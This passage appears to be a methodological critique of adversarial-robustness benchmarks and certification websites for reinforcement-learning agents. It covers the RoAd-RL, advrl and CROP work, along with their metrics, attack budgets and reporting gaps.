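In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) present a library and a benchmark of six agents in a lunar-landing task and a highway-driving task. They tested each agent with several attacks and defences at five budgets from 0 to 0.05, using 120 episodes per budget. One of the attacks, JSMA, changes only the few numbers in the observation that influence the network most. They leave certification and attacks that don't need the agent's gradients to future work.

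For each combination, the results table gives only the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the same area for the agent without attack or defence. This ratio discards the shape of the curve. An agent whose return falls steadily from 100 to 50 scores 0.75, and so does one that keeps 100 up to a budget of 0.025 and then falls to 0 at 0.05. The library can also compute CVaR, but across episodes rather than across attackers, and the results table doesn't include it.

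Several of the scores would be hard to interpret without more detail:

- PPO in the lunar-landing task scores up to 1.88, which would mean that it gained from being attacked. Mohan and colleagues warn that this isn't genuine robustness, because the agent was poor to begin with.
- PPO in the highway task scores exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence. The likeliest explanation is that it drives the same way whatever it observes.
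- DQN in the lunar-landing task scores 0.793 under FGSM and 0.848 under PGD. PGD could have made the same changes as FGSM, so it can't have found the worst ones. Each of its ten steps covers a tenth of the budget, so it reaches the edge of the permitted range only if every step goes the same way.
- Agents with continuous actions have an ℓ2 budget and the others an ℓ∞ budget. With the 25 numbers of the highway task, the second kind of budget allows changes up to five times as large in ℓ2 size, so the scores of the two groups aren't comparable.

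The attacks also seem to be designed without accounting for the defences. In the library, an attack receives the observation and the policy, and the defence then processes the altered observation. Mohan and colleagues found that averaging the last three observations was the most reliable defence in the lunar-landing task, raising one agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. An attacker who knew about the averaging might shift several consecutive observations in the same direction and undo much of that gain.

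Andam and colleagues released advrl, the library they used for their experiments, which does most of the record-keeping an attack report needs. It saves the weights, the statistics for rescaling observations, the settings and the exact command for each trained agent. It also saves the settings, the random seeds and the reward of every episode for each attack, so anyone can recompute the averages.

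The minimum in the library's summary file for an attack is the return of the worst episode, which can fall below V* by chance. To get the minimum or the CVaR over attackers, the evaluator has to combine the files from many runs. The library already uses bound propagation during training to bound the actions an adversary could cause. A certificate for the return would also need to carry those bounds through the environment, as CAROL does with its learned model.

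The plots on Wu and colleagues' CROP website come closest to the recommended one. They show the certified bound as a solid line and the reward under PGD as a dashed line on the same axes for CartPole, Pong, Freeway and the highway task, with a separate column for each noise level. The site's text omits most of the conditions, including the number of samples, the confidence level and the starting state. It also omits that the proofs for the mean and median bounds assume an adversary that fixes its changes in advance.

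These details appear in the paper and on the website, but the two don't always agree. The website says the tree search for the highway task covers 30 steps, while Wu and colleagues give 10 steps in the paper. Readers need to know which is right to judge how much a certified return is worth.

The website also shows only one attack per plot. Wu and colleagues explain in the paper that they ran attacks only as a demonstration, since a certificate holds whatever the attacker does. But to judge how tight the certificate is, readers would need stronger attacks on the same plot.
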